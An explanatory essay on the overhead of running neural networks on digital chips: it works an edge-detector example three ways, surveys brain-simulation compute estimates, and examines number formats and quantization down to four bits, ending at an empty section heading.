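# The cost of running neural networks on digital computers, and whether AGI will remain a neural network

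## What is being emulated, and three meanings of overhead

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The idea dates from the 1940s and is loosely based on nerve cells. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks that run on digital chips. These chips store numbers in memory and fetch them to do arithmetic, whereas a brain's connections both store what it has learned and perform the computation.

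That mismatch raises the question of cost, and also of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, will be a neural network or some other kind of software that suits digital machines better. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) argues that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI, but the 2024 journal version describes AGI as an agent that far surpasses the most gifted human minds. A network could fall well short of that standard and still be AGI in the ordinary sense.

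### Neurons, layers and training

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f. The output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a neuron with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −50 receives two neighbouring pixels from a grey photograph, with brightness running from 0 to 255. If the left pixel is 200 and the right one is 90, the total is 200 − 90 − 50 = 60, and the neuron outputs 60. If the pixels are swapped, the total is −160, so it outputs 0. This neuron detects a drop in brightness of more than 50 from left to right. A second neuron with weights −1 and 1 and the same bias detects a rise of more than 50, and together they form an edge detector.

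Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer. If each neuron's weights are one row of a table, or matrix, a single matrix multiplication computes the weighted sums for the whole layer. Multiplying the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) by the pixels (200, 90) gives (110, −110), and after the biases and the nonlinear function the layer's output is (60, 0). A third neuron adds these two outputs and signals an edge if the sum is above zero. These three neurons form a complete network with six weights and two biases. Large language models have billions of weights and a more elaborate layout, but most of their computation is also matrix multiplication.

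The network fails without the nonlinear function, because the first two neurons would output a − b − 50 and b − a − 50, which add up to −100 for every pair of pixels. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks built out of physical materials, gives the general rule that a purely linear network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, however many layers it has.

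A person can pick eight numbers by hand but not billions, so a training program sets the weights of a large network. It runs the network on many examples, measures the error, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that helps and repeats the process. This method is called gradient descent. "Neural form" here means computation by many simple units whose weights come from gradient-based training.

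Training a frontier model takes about 10²⁵ multiply-and-add operations, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, a survey of current designs. Training happens once per model, while inference, which means running the finished network, happens every time someone uses it. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in both. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory layout, explains that when a language model produces text on a graphics chip, most of the time goes to multiplying by weight matrices.

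### How a processor runs a layer

A conventional program computes a weighted sum with a short loop. Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, gave the standard version, which sets c to zero and then, for each i, replaces c with c + a(i) × b(i). His example was a bill, where a holds prices and b holds quantities. If a holds weights and b holds inputs, the same loop computes a neuron's total. On each pass the processor fetches a weight and an input, multiplies them and adds the product to the running total. At the end it stores the result.

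The fetching is necessary because ordinary computers keep memory and processor apart. This is called the von Neumann design, after John von Neumann, whose *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) divided the machine into an arithmetic part, a control part and a memory, with input and output attached. The memory holds instructions as well as data, so the same machine can do a new job when given a new program. But all instructions and data have to pass through the link between memory and processor, which Backus named the "von Neumann bottleneck". In neural networks, this traffic also uses a lot of energy.

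Von Neumann had neurons in mind when he wrote the *First Draft*. It describes nerve cells as on-off elements of the same general kind as relays, and observes that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could imitate a simplified neuron. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, its only citation was to the 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed such simplified neurons. But von Neumann arranged the elements very differently from a brain, whose slow parts all work at once. A vacuum tube could react in about a microsecond, against roughly a millisecond for a synapse, which was fast enough for a machine to take its steps one after another and save on equipment. According to Végh's *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, engineers have since mostly simulated inherently parallel networks on inherently sequential computing elements.

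Chips differ in how far they depart from that arrangement. A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, and uses much of its circuitry to control what runs next. An Arm engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Von Neumann Is Struggling* said that "this flexibility comes at a cost in terms of power and peak performance". *Neuromorphic Computing* (Jung, Kalcher and colleagues, 2023) explains that the graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for games and does thousands of small independent calculations at once. The GPUs that now run AI are closer to single-purpose chips. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes them as cores specialised in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory.

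Google originally built its tensor processing unit (TPU) for that purpose. Its core is a grid of multiply-and-add cells that pass numbers to their neighbours. *Improving inference time in multi-TPU systems with profiled model segmentation* (2025) works through an example in which a 3 × 3 grid computes the weighted sums of three neurons with three inputs each. Google's data-centre chips have mostly used 128 × 128 grids, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, so each grid can do 16,384 multiply-adds per clock cycle. The chip copies blocks of weights and inputs from its main memory into a smaller, faster one, feeds them through the grid, and copies the results back.

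So a TPU is still digital and still fetches its weights. A circuit built for one particular network could instead give every weight its own physical component, so that electric currents add up where they meet. Nobody runs a leading model that way. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use digital accelerators. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, Peake reports, and Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, which use the same kind of grid. OpenAI serves some of its models on wafer-sized processors from Cerebras.

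### What universality promises

Turing (1950) explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a digital computer with enough storage and the right program can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps between definite states. We therefore don't need to build a new machine for each new process, "considerations of speed apart". An artificial neural network, in practice, is arithmetic on numbers with a fixed count of digits, so this result covers it completely.

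A brain is a harder case because, as Turing accepted, the nervous system is continuous, and a small error in the size of one impulse may make a large difference to the next. He replied by considering a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, an analog calculator of the period. A digital computer could not predict its exact output, but it could give the right sort of answer. If asked for π, it could choose among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. This argument is about behaviour and doesn't show that a computer could track one particular brain impulse by impulse.

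The guarantee holds whether the imitation takes twice as long as the original or a billion times as long, so it does not limit the cost. Turing estimated that parts of the machines of 1950 worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which should leave a margin to cover "losses of speed arising in many ways". But this compares a single part with a single nerve cell. Billions of nerve cells work simultaneously, so a machine that performs its steps one at a time can quickly lose a thousandfold advantage.

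### Three ratios

Emulation overhead refers to the additional resources needed to make one kind of machine imitate another. It is always a ratio, so a claim that neural networks are "a thousand times less efficient" on digital computers is meaningless without a stated baseline. People who make such claims tend to have one of three comparisons in mind, which support quite different conclusions.

| | Cost being measured | Divided by | What a large value argues for |
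|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation overhead** | Modelling a system's small parts, such as neurons or transistors | Computing directly what those parts achieve together | A coarser model of the same system |
| **Hardware overhead** | Running a given network on a general digital processor | Running it on hardware built for it | New chips for the same network |
| **Representation overhead** | Doing a task with a neural network | Doing it with the best explicit program | Giving up the network for that task |

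An explicit program is software made of readable instructions, branches and data structures, with no learned weights. "Cost" can mean energy, time or a count of operations, as long as both sides of a comparison use the same measure.

The choice of measure can change the overhead a lot. Google's first TPU had 29 times the throughput of a CPU on neural-network inference and 80 times its energy efficiency, figures that Peake takes from a 2018 lecture by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson. The CPU's hardware overhead was therefore 29 in throughput or 80 in energy. Both numbers are out of date as a guide to AI in general, because the work has moved from CPUs to chips full of matrix units, and the gap would be far smaller if measured against a current GPU. Google responded to the CPU's overhead by building a different chip and continuing to run neural networks.

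### One edge, computed three ways

The edge detector is small enough that all three ratios can be calculated by hand. An explicit program needs three operations: subtract one brightness from the other, drop any minus sign, and compare the result with 50. The three-neuron network gives the same answer with fourteen operations: six multiplications, five additions and three comparisons. Its representation overhead is 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.7.

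Now suppose the program simulates the three neurons as living cells. It has to track each cell's voltage for the tenth of a second it takes to count the cell's pulses. With steps of, say, a tenth of a millisecond, that is 1,000 steps per cell. If each step takes ten operations, a round and fairly modest assumption, the total is 30,000 operations. The network takes fourteen, so the simulation overhead is about 2,100. A more detailed model of the cell would raise the overhead without changing the answer.

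For hardware overhead, the fetches have to be counted as well. To run the network in the ordinary way, a simple processor fetches fourteen instructions, eight weights and biases and two pixels, and then performs its fourteen operations, making 38 steps. A circuit made for this one network fetches only the two pixels. Its weights are all 1 or −1, so the six multiplications turn into plain wiring or changes of sign, and eight operations remain. That makes ten steps against 38, a hardware overhead of nearly four. (In a real chip the steps don't all cost the same, and a fetch from distant memory costs far more than an addition.)

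The ratio of 10,000 between the simulated cells and the three-line program combines different kinds of overhead. Almost all of it comes from modelling voltages, which no language model does, so it isn't a strong argument against neural networks. A GPU running Claude or Gemini computes the network's weighted sums directly, so its simulation overhead is about one. The network is defined by this arithmetic, and the chip has no finer-grained system to reproduce. Figures for the compute needed to simulate a brain therefore don't apply to running an AI model.

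People also confuse hardware overhead with representation overhead, and this mistake is easier to make. On the simple processor, the explicit program takes nine steps: it fetches three instructions, two pixels and the threshold, then performs three operations. The network takes 38 steps on the same processor but only ten on its own circuit, almost as few as the program. A fair comparison would give the program its own circuit too, and it would then clearly need fewer steps again. But a network that looks wasteful on a CPU may just be running on the wrong chip, and a large hardware overhead is not evidence that an explicit program would do better.

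Only a large representation overhead is an argument for dropping the network, and measuring it requires an explicit program to compare the network against. A program that detects a jump in brightness between two pixels is easy to write. Programmers tried for decades to write rules by hand for outlining every dog in a photograph, and trained networks outperformed those rules. On such a task, the best explicit program may need more computation than the network to reach the same accuracy, which puts the ratio below one, or there may be no explicit program that reaches it with any amount of computation.

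## How the level of detail sets the cost of simulating a brain

The edge detector took about 2,100 times more computation when a program simulated its three neurons as living cells, but that figure depends on an invented cell model. Nobody can work out the same ratio for a real brain, because nobody knows what most of its circuits compute or how much computation it would take to do that directly. Digital chips are an easier place to start, because their designers know what the parts and the whole chip do.

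### Chips modelled one transistor at a time

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, imagined estimating a chip's computing power by counting its parts, without understanding its design. The V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Counting one floating-point operation (FLOP), such as an addition or a multiplication, per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The chip actually delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

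The gap is so large because one multiplication on the chip uses thousands of transistors, while many others store data, move it or sit idle. The estimator also allots a whole FLOP to each transistor, which only switches on or off, so the simulating machine in effect uses thousands of its own transistors to imitate one.

Programmers have tried this with a much simpler chip, the 6502, which ran at about 1 MHz in many home computers of the late 1970s. Michael Steil and collaborators simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer running at about 1 GHz, and the simulated chip reached about 1 kHz. The host therefore used about a million clock cycles for each simulated cycle. This ratio understates the overhead, because a modern processor does more work per cycle. In an account that Carlsmith quotes, the host was perhaps two million times as fast as the original chip and the simulation still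 ran a thousand times slower, which would make the overhead about two billion.

An emulator that reproduces the 6502 processor's instructions but not its transistors gives programs the same results, and on any laptop it easily runs faster than the original chip. But the programmer needs to know the instruction set to write it. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience could recover that kind of knowledge from a simulated 6502 in which they could observe and alter everything. They failed to find a meaningful description of how the processor organises its work. Neuroscientists have far worse access to a brain, which makes it hard for them to tell which details a model can leave out.

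### The retina at two levels of detail

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the few neural circuits whose job is fairly well understood. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it to estimate the cost of doing a circuit's job without modelling its cells. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports on edges or motion in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

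10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 1,000 per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses (spikes) in a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

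More recent models of the retina require far more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network to predict when a salamander's ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, would fire in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that a version covering 2,500 cells would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 10⁷ per cell. For the million ganglion cells in a human retina, that makes 10¹³ FLOP/s. The same method gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells, though this assumes that each cell needs its own network. These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's.

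The two approaches involve different tasks. Moravec's programs can use any method to find edges and movement, while the networks have to predict the spikes of particular cells, including quirks that may not matter to vision. Part of the gap arises because the retina does more than Moravec counted. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Carlsmith doubts that these extra functions could increase the computation needed by four or five powers of ten, and a comparison with ordinary computer vision supports him. EfficientNet-B2, a network that recognises whole objects as well as edges, names the main object in a photograph about as well as a person can. It takes about 10⁹ FLOPs per image, so processing ten images per second takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, less than half the computation needed to predict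 the spikes of 2,500 ganglion cells.

A coarse model takes little computation to run but is hard to write, because somebody has to discover what the group of neurons is for and then find an efficient program that does it. A fine-grained model takes more computation, but its builders can work from a wiring diagram and a good description of each cell without understanding the circuit's purpose.

### From single cells to the whole brain

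In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), Bostrom used this contrast to set two bounds on the hardware that human-level AI would need. The lower bound was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, which requires simulating groups of a thousand neurons efficiently. For the upper bound, Bostrom assumed that each neuron would be simulated individually. He took 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses (junctions between neurons) each, and assumed that every synapse carries 100 signals per second, with 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷.

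The bounds differ by a factor of a thousand, but the level of detail explains only part of that. A rate of 100 signals per second is almost certainly too high as an average. Spikes use a lot of energy, and Lennie (2003) calculated from the brain's energy supply that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second. At the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that Carlsmith uses, Bostrom's upper bound drops to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵, not far above Moravec's figure.

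Carlsmith's own estimate begins with a similar count. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. In the simplest model, each spike takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Allowing 100 FLOPs per spike also covers how the signal builds and fades, and probably the changes in synapses that make up learning. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

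A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires, and here the choice of model matters enormously. Carlsmith compared several, with the last row an especially loose guess:

| How the program models a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple nonlinear function, as in an artificial network, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce common firing patterns | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
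| Hodgkin–Huxley model: electric currents through the cell membrane, ignoring the cell's shape | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to predict a detailed model of a cortical neuron | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |
| Detailed model of a cortical neuron, with its branches | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

Every row describes the same brain, but the computing power needed to simulate it varies by a factor of 100 billion depending on the level of detail. There is also no natural upper limit, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate that simulating the brain's individual molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

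Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than a computer would need to match what people can do, so 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is the top of his range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are guesses about what would suffice, based partly on interviews with experts who disagree with each other, and a cleverly designed program might need much less.

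The range could be too low because it includes computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that had to update every synapse every millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Neurons may also do complicated processing in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of one detailed model neuron, which is the source of the 10²¹ in the table. But this doesn't mean a neuron can do everything a seven-layer network can. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer even though the hurricane itself isn't a supercomputer.

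Analog processes are another reason. When two currents meet in a cell, they add up without any separate machinery for addition. Charge leaks through the membrane and chemicals diffuse, simultaneously and continuously. A digital program has to divide the cell into pieces and time into steps, then calculate the change in every piece at every step. If the brain's abilities depend on the details of such processes, a digital machine may be unable to avoid a lot of computation to reproduce what tissue does with almost no extra resources. Part of this overhead would come from the hardware, since a chip that used similar physics might avoid it.

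Often, though, the physics in a cell may just carry out simple arithmetic. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump clear of approaching objects, and researchers think the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body amounts to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. A program can do those operations directly. Neurons also seem to duplicate each other's work. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers might summarise it. Some of this duplication probably protects against noise, which digital computers hardly have.

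A simplified model can also miss some of what a circuit does. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that control its muscles. A program could generate a steady rhythm without simulating neurons, but Eve Marder, an expert on these neurons, told Carlsmith that the circuit's biological machinery also lets it move smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models can't do. Carlsmith still finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. The chip examples favour that view, since counting parts gave far too high an estimate of a machine's known capacity.

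### What brain simulations have cost in practice

In 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (University of Electro-Communications, 2025), and it modeled each neuron as a tree of connected compartments. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

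*CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a newer simulator, adds that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's computing nodes and performed an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Together, these figures imply about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for each second of activity, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰ per neuron. With the same amount of computation per neuron, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in real time would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This estimate is about 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and it is based on working software rather than a guess about how much computation a detailed neuron needs. However, it applies to simulation at this level of detail and is not evidence that thinking requires such detail.

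Despite the computation it requires, the mouse model is not a faithful copy of a mouse brain. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that running such a model doesn't make it "complete or accurate", and that biological realism would need much more experimental data.

Simpler neurons allow much larger simulations. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 GPUs, running 120 times slower than real time. It had nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the mouse model but ran only about four times slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists an earlier run on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. The Fudan team gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number, and inferred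 the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. *CerebroSim* reports a later whole-brain simulation with 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer, about twice the Fudan total and within the range of estimates for a human brain.

Schons estimates that simulating a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would require 20,000 GPUs, compared with 20 for a mouse brain. Even then the simulation would run slowly, because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data. The Fugaku run also suggests this limit, since it reached 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only about 2% of the speed that Carlsmith lists for the whole machine. Operation counts such as 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ leave out the time spent moving data, so a computer that nominally meets them could still be much too slow.

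But a lack of data holds the field back more than a lack of computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers still lack data on how each neuron responds and how strongly it affects the others.

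### Why AI models don't pay this cost

These figures don't apply to language models, whose simulation overhead on a GPU is about one. An artificial neuron is closest to the first row of the table. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, whose designers borrowed a rough idea from birds without copying their feathers and muscles.

Someone simulating a brain might model every ion channel and later find that a weighted sum would have been enough, a risk that does not arise with an artificial network. The factors of 200,000 for the V100 and a million or more for the 6502 would apply to a language model only if someone simulated a GPU's transistors and ran the model on the simulated chip.

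## The cost of exact digital arithmetic

A language model needs a huge number of multiplications, though it doesn't need to simulate cells. A digital chip computes each multiplication exactly, bit by bit, before rounding the result to fit its number format. The energy required depends on how many bits each number has and how much the chip does besides multiplying.

### Inside one multiplication

A digital multiplier uses a binary version of the long multiplication children learn at school. Suppose a weight is 13 and an input is 11, or 1101 and 1011 in binary. The circuit multiplies every bit of the weight by every bit of the input. This takes 16 AND gates, small circuits that output 1 only if both of their inputs are 1. Their outputs form four rows called partial products, and a bank of adders shifts the rows and sums them:

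1101 + 11010 + 000000 + 1101000 = 10001111

In decimal, that is 13 + 26 + 0 + 104 = 143.

Multiplying two b-bit numbers takes b² AND gates, or 64 for eight-bit numbers, plus a similar number of adders. The energy of a multiplication therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. An addition needs only about one small adder per bit, so its energy grows in proportion to the number of bits.

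Each gate consists of a few transistors that connect an output wire to the power supply or ground. When the output goes from 0 to 1 and back, charge flows onto the wire and drains away. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives the energy of this cycle as CV², where V is the supply voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. Switching the lowest bit of a number takes about as much energy as switching the highest, although in an eight-bit number the highest bit counts for 128 times as much. An analog circuit can get a rough product of two numbers from a single component, without computing each bit of the result.

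The standard energy figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz of Stanford. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reproduced them in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). They are in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and apply to the 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which is now several generations old:

| Number format | Add | Multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 32-bit integer | 0.1 | 3.1 |
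| 16-bit floating point | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.9 | 3.7 |

Floating point is a binary form of scientific notation, in which some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent. For integers, going from 8 to 32 bits makes a multiplication use 15.5 times as much energy, close to the 16 times expected if energy grows with the square of the number of bits. An addition uses only about three times as much.

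At Nvidia's 2026 developer conference, Dally said that one multiply-add in NVFP4, the company's four-bit format, takes 10 femtojoules (0.01 picojoules), according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026). A 32-bit floating-point multiply-add took 4.6 picojoules in Horowitz's table, or 460 times as much. Better transistors explain only a small part of this difference. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) credits them with a threefold gain between 2012 and 2024, as Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one.

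### The cost of instructions

A processor also has to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it refers to. Dally puts the energy for these steps on an Nvidia GPU at about 30 picojoules, again scaled to 45 nanometres. The cost is the same whether the instruction asks for one multiplication or dozens, so Nvidia's designers kept adding instructions that do more:

| Instruction | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Instruction cost ÷ arithmetic |
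|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 20 |
| Four multiply-adds at once | 6 | 5 |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 0.27 |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 0.19 |

The 16-bit matrix instruction, introduced in 2017, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Dally lists the overhead of the two matrix instructions as 22% and 16% of the total energy, a different measure from the one used for the smaller instructions. In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) in Singapore, he put the overhead of the GPUs that Nvidia now ships at about 11%.

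CPUs have far more overhead. Many of them guess which instructions will come next and discard the work if the guess is wrong. Dally told the Singapore audience that fetching and decoding take about 100 times as much energy on a CPU, which would raise the overhead of a single multiply-add from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to 2,000 times. That figure is rough. Dally's 2023 slides give 250 picojoules for one instruction on an older Arm processor, which is nearly 8,000 times the energy of a 16-bit integer addition but only about 170 times the 1.5 picojoules the table lists for a multiply-add. Instructions that process a few numbers at once help, but slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing, show that the arithmetic units still use only a small share of a processor's energy when it encodes video this way.

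Google solved the same problem with the grid of multiply-and-add cells in its TPU. The first version's 256 × 256 grid needed no complex control logic and used each fetched number more than 100 times (Jouppi, 2025, *Architectures for the AI Era*). This cut the energy overhead per operation by more than a factor of ten.

"General-purpose overhead" therefore describes a CPU running a neural network well, but not a modern GPU. If Dally's 11% is right, a chip with no instructions would save only about a tenth of the energy of a matrix multiplication. The figure comes from a company that sells programmable chips, and it leaves out the energy for moving data to and from memory, which can be much larger. Schilling (2026) reports in *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* that the startup Etched has built the transformer architecture that language models use directly into its chip. If the figure holds,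 any large advantage would have to come from something other than the missing instructions, such as fitting in more multipliers or moving less data. Specialising is also risky. Dally's example is DeepSeek V3, which relates words to each other in a new way, so a chip hardwired for the old way could not have run it well.

### Why networks can use coarse numbers

Most of the remaining savings come from using shorter numbers. A neural network often works well even when its weights are off by about 10%. Thousands of weights contribute to each sum, and rounding raises some and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel. If 10,000 products have independent errors of similar size, the error in their total is only about 100 times a single error. The network's output is also often a choice, such as which word comes next, and a small error changes that choice only if the top two options are nearly tied.

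Errors in the same direction don't cancel, however. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) found that eight-bit integers can harm training because their range, −128 to 127, includes one extra negative value, which gave the training signal a persistent negative bias. Limiting the range to −127 to 127 removed the bias.

Very short formats also cover a narrow range of values. Each element in NVFP4 can be only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these, so every group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.12. Dividing by a scale of 0.02 turns it into 6. A weight of 0.047 becomes 2.35, which the chip rounds to 2, and multiplying by the scale again gives 0.04. The scale takes eight bits, or half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses four and a half bits per number in total.

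Chen and colleagues derive how much accuracy each bit provides. For b-bit integers, and leaving out a small correction for rounding the scale, the ratio of signal to rounding error in decibels is about

4.78 + 6.02b − 20 log₁₀(κ)

where κ is the largest number in the group divided by the typical (root-mean-square) one. Each extra bit halves the gap between neighbouring values. That cuts the power of the error to a quarter, which is 6 decibels.

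Small groups matter because of the last term. A single outlier stretches the scale and leaves large gaps between the values available to the other numbers. Chen and colleagues measured κ in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model from Meta. Its 75th percentile was 12 when a whole channel of numbers shared one scale, but 2.4 in groups of 16. According to the formula, the smaller groups gain 14 decibels, or more than two bits of accuracy.

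If a few weights lie far from zero, it can also help to set them to a cutoff closer to zero, so that the chip can use its available values where most of the weights lie. Dally estimates that choosing the best cutoff makes four bits almost as good as six.

With these methods, the ratio averaged about 40 decibels for eight-bit integers and 20.6 for NVFP4 in Chen and colleagues' measurements. These ratios correspond to typical errors of about 1% and 9% of a typical number's size.

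### From 32 bits to 4

In 2012, people trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers because the Nvidia GPUs they used were built for graphics and scientific computing. Peake dates Nvidia's full-speed support for 16-bit floating point to 2016, eight-bit integers to 2018, eight-bit floating point to 2022 and four-bit floating point to 2024. Dally credits shorter numbers with a factor of 32 in the roughly 5,000-fold gain in single-GPU performance over 12 years. More complex instructions contributed another factor of 12.5.

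Google developed its own 16-bit format. To save space, its software already kept only the first 16 bits of each 32-bit number, which preserved the range but reduced the precision. Jouppi recalls that the team built the second TPU around this format, now known as bfloat16. The chip multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the products in 32 bits, so its results matched those of the existing software.

Training with eight-bit numbers instead of sixteen-bit ones now seems to reduce accuracy very little. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) in three formats. It averaged 56.9% on six common-sense reasoning tests with 16-bit bfloat16, 56.9% with eight-bit floating point and 57.0% with eight-bit integers. A model with three billion weights, trained on twice as much text, scored 64.5%, 64.1% and 64.3% in the same order. Both models are far smaller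 than a frontier model, so this experiment alone can't rule out a larger drop in accuracy at that scale.

Chip designers now give so much of a GPU's area to short number formats that using them to emulate a longer format can save energy. To multiply two 32-bit numbers, a program can split each into three bfloat16 pieces and multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other, making nine products. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's GB200, large matrix multiplications done this way took less than half as long as on the chip's own 32-bit units and were about 40% more power-efficient.

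### Where precision stops being free

Losses from rounding begin to matter at four bits. *M2XFP* (2026), a paper on a four-bit format that rivals NVFP4, tested the effect of adding a little extra information about the true size of NVFP4 numbers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell in all six comparisons, in one case from 7.18 to 6.85, so plain NVFP4 had lost at least that much accuracy to rounding. The competing four-bit designs in the paper had to keep some of their numbers at eight bits to match the new format's accuracy, and one did so for more than half of its tensors (blocks of weights or inputs).

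Average test scores may also understate the damage from compression. Chen and colleagues warn that a compressed model can keep its score while its behaviour changes a lot, so they compared the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. Jouppi raises a similar concern about services with very many users, where "one mistake in a billion can make the news".

Four-bit arithmetic also saves less energy than its bit width suggests. A common proxy for the amount of computation multiplies the bits in each weight by the bits in each input, which implies that four-bit arithmetic should use a quarter of the energy of eight-bit arithmetic. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026) uses this proxy but cautions that it doesn't measure energy or running time. In Chen and colleagues' hardware model, NVFP4 uses 55% of the energy of eight-bit floating point. In *MX-Like Tensor Core for LLM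 Inference with NPU Integration* (2026), the lowest-power four-bit design draws 38.3 milliwatts, or 59% of the eight-bit baseline's 64.5, but the paper rules it out because of its poor accuracy.

The square rule fails here because it applies only to the multiplier, which is already tiny at these sizes. The accumulator, the circuit that keeps the running total, still needs many bits and takes up 39% to 66% of the arithmetic circuits' area in that paper. On Nvidia's B200, halving the length of the numbers doubled the speed, where a square rule would have quadrupled it. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports about 1,930 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 3,851 at eight and 7,700 at four.

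### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

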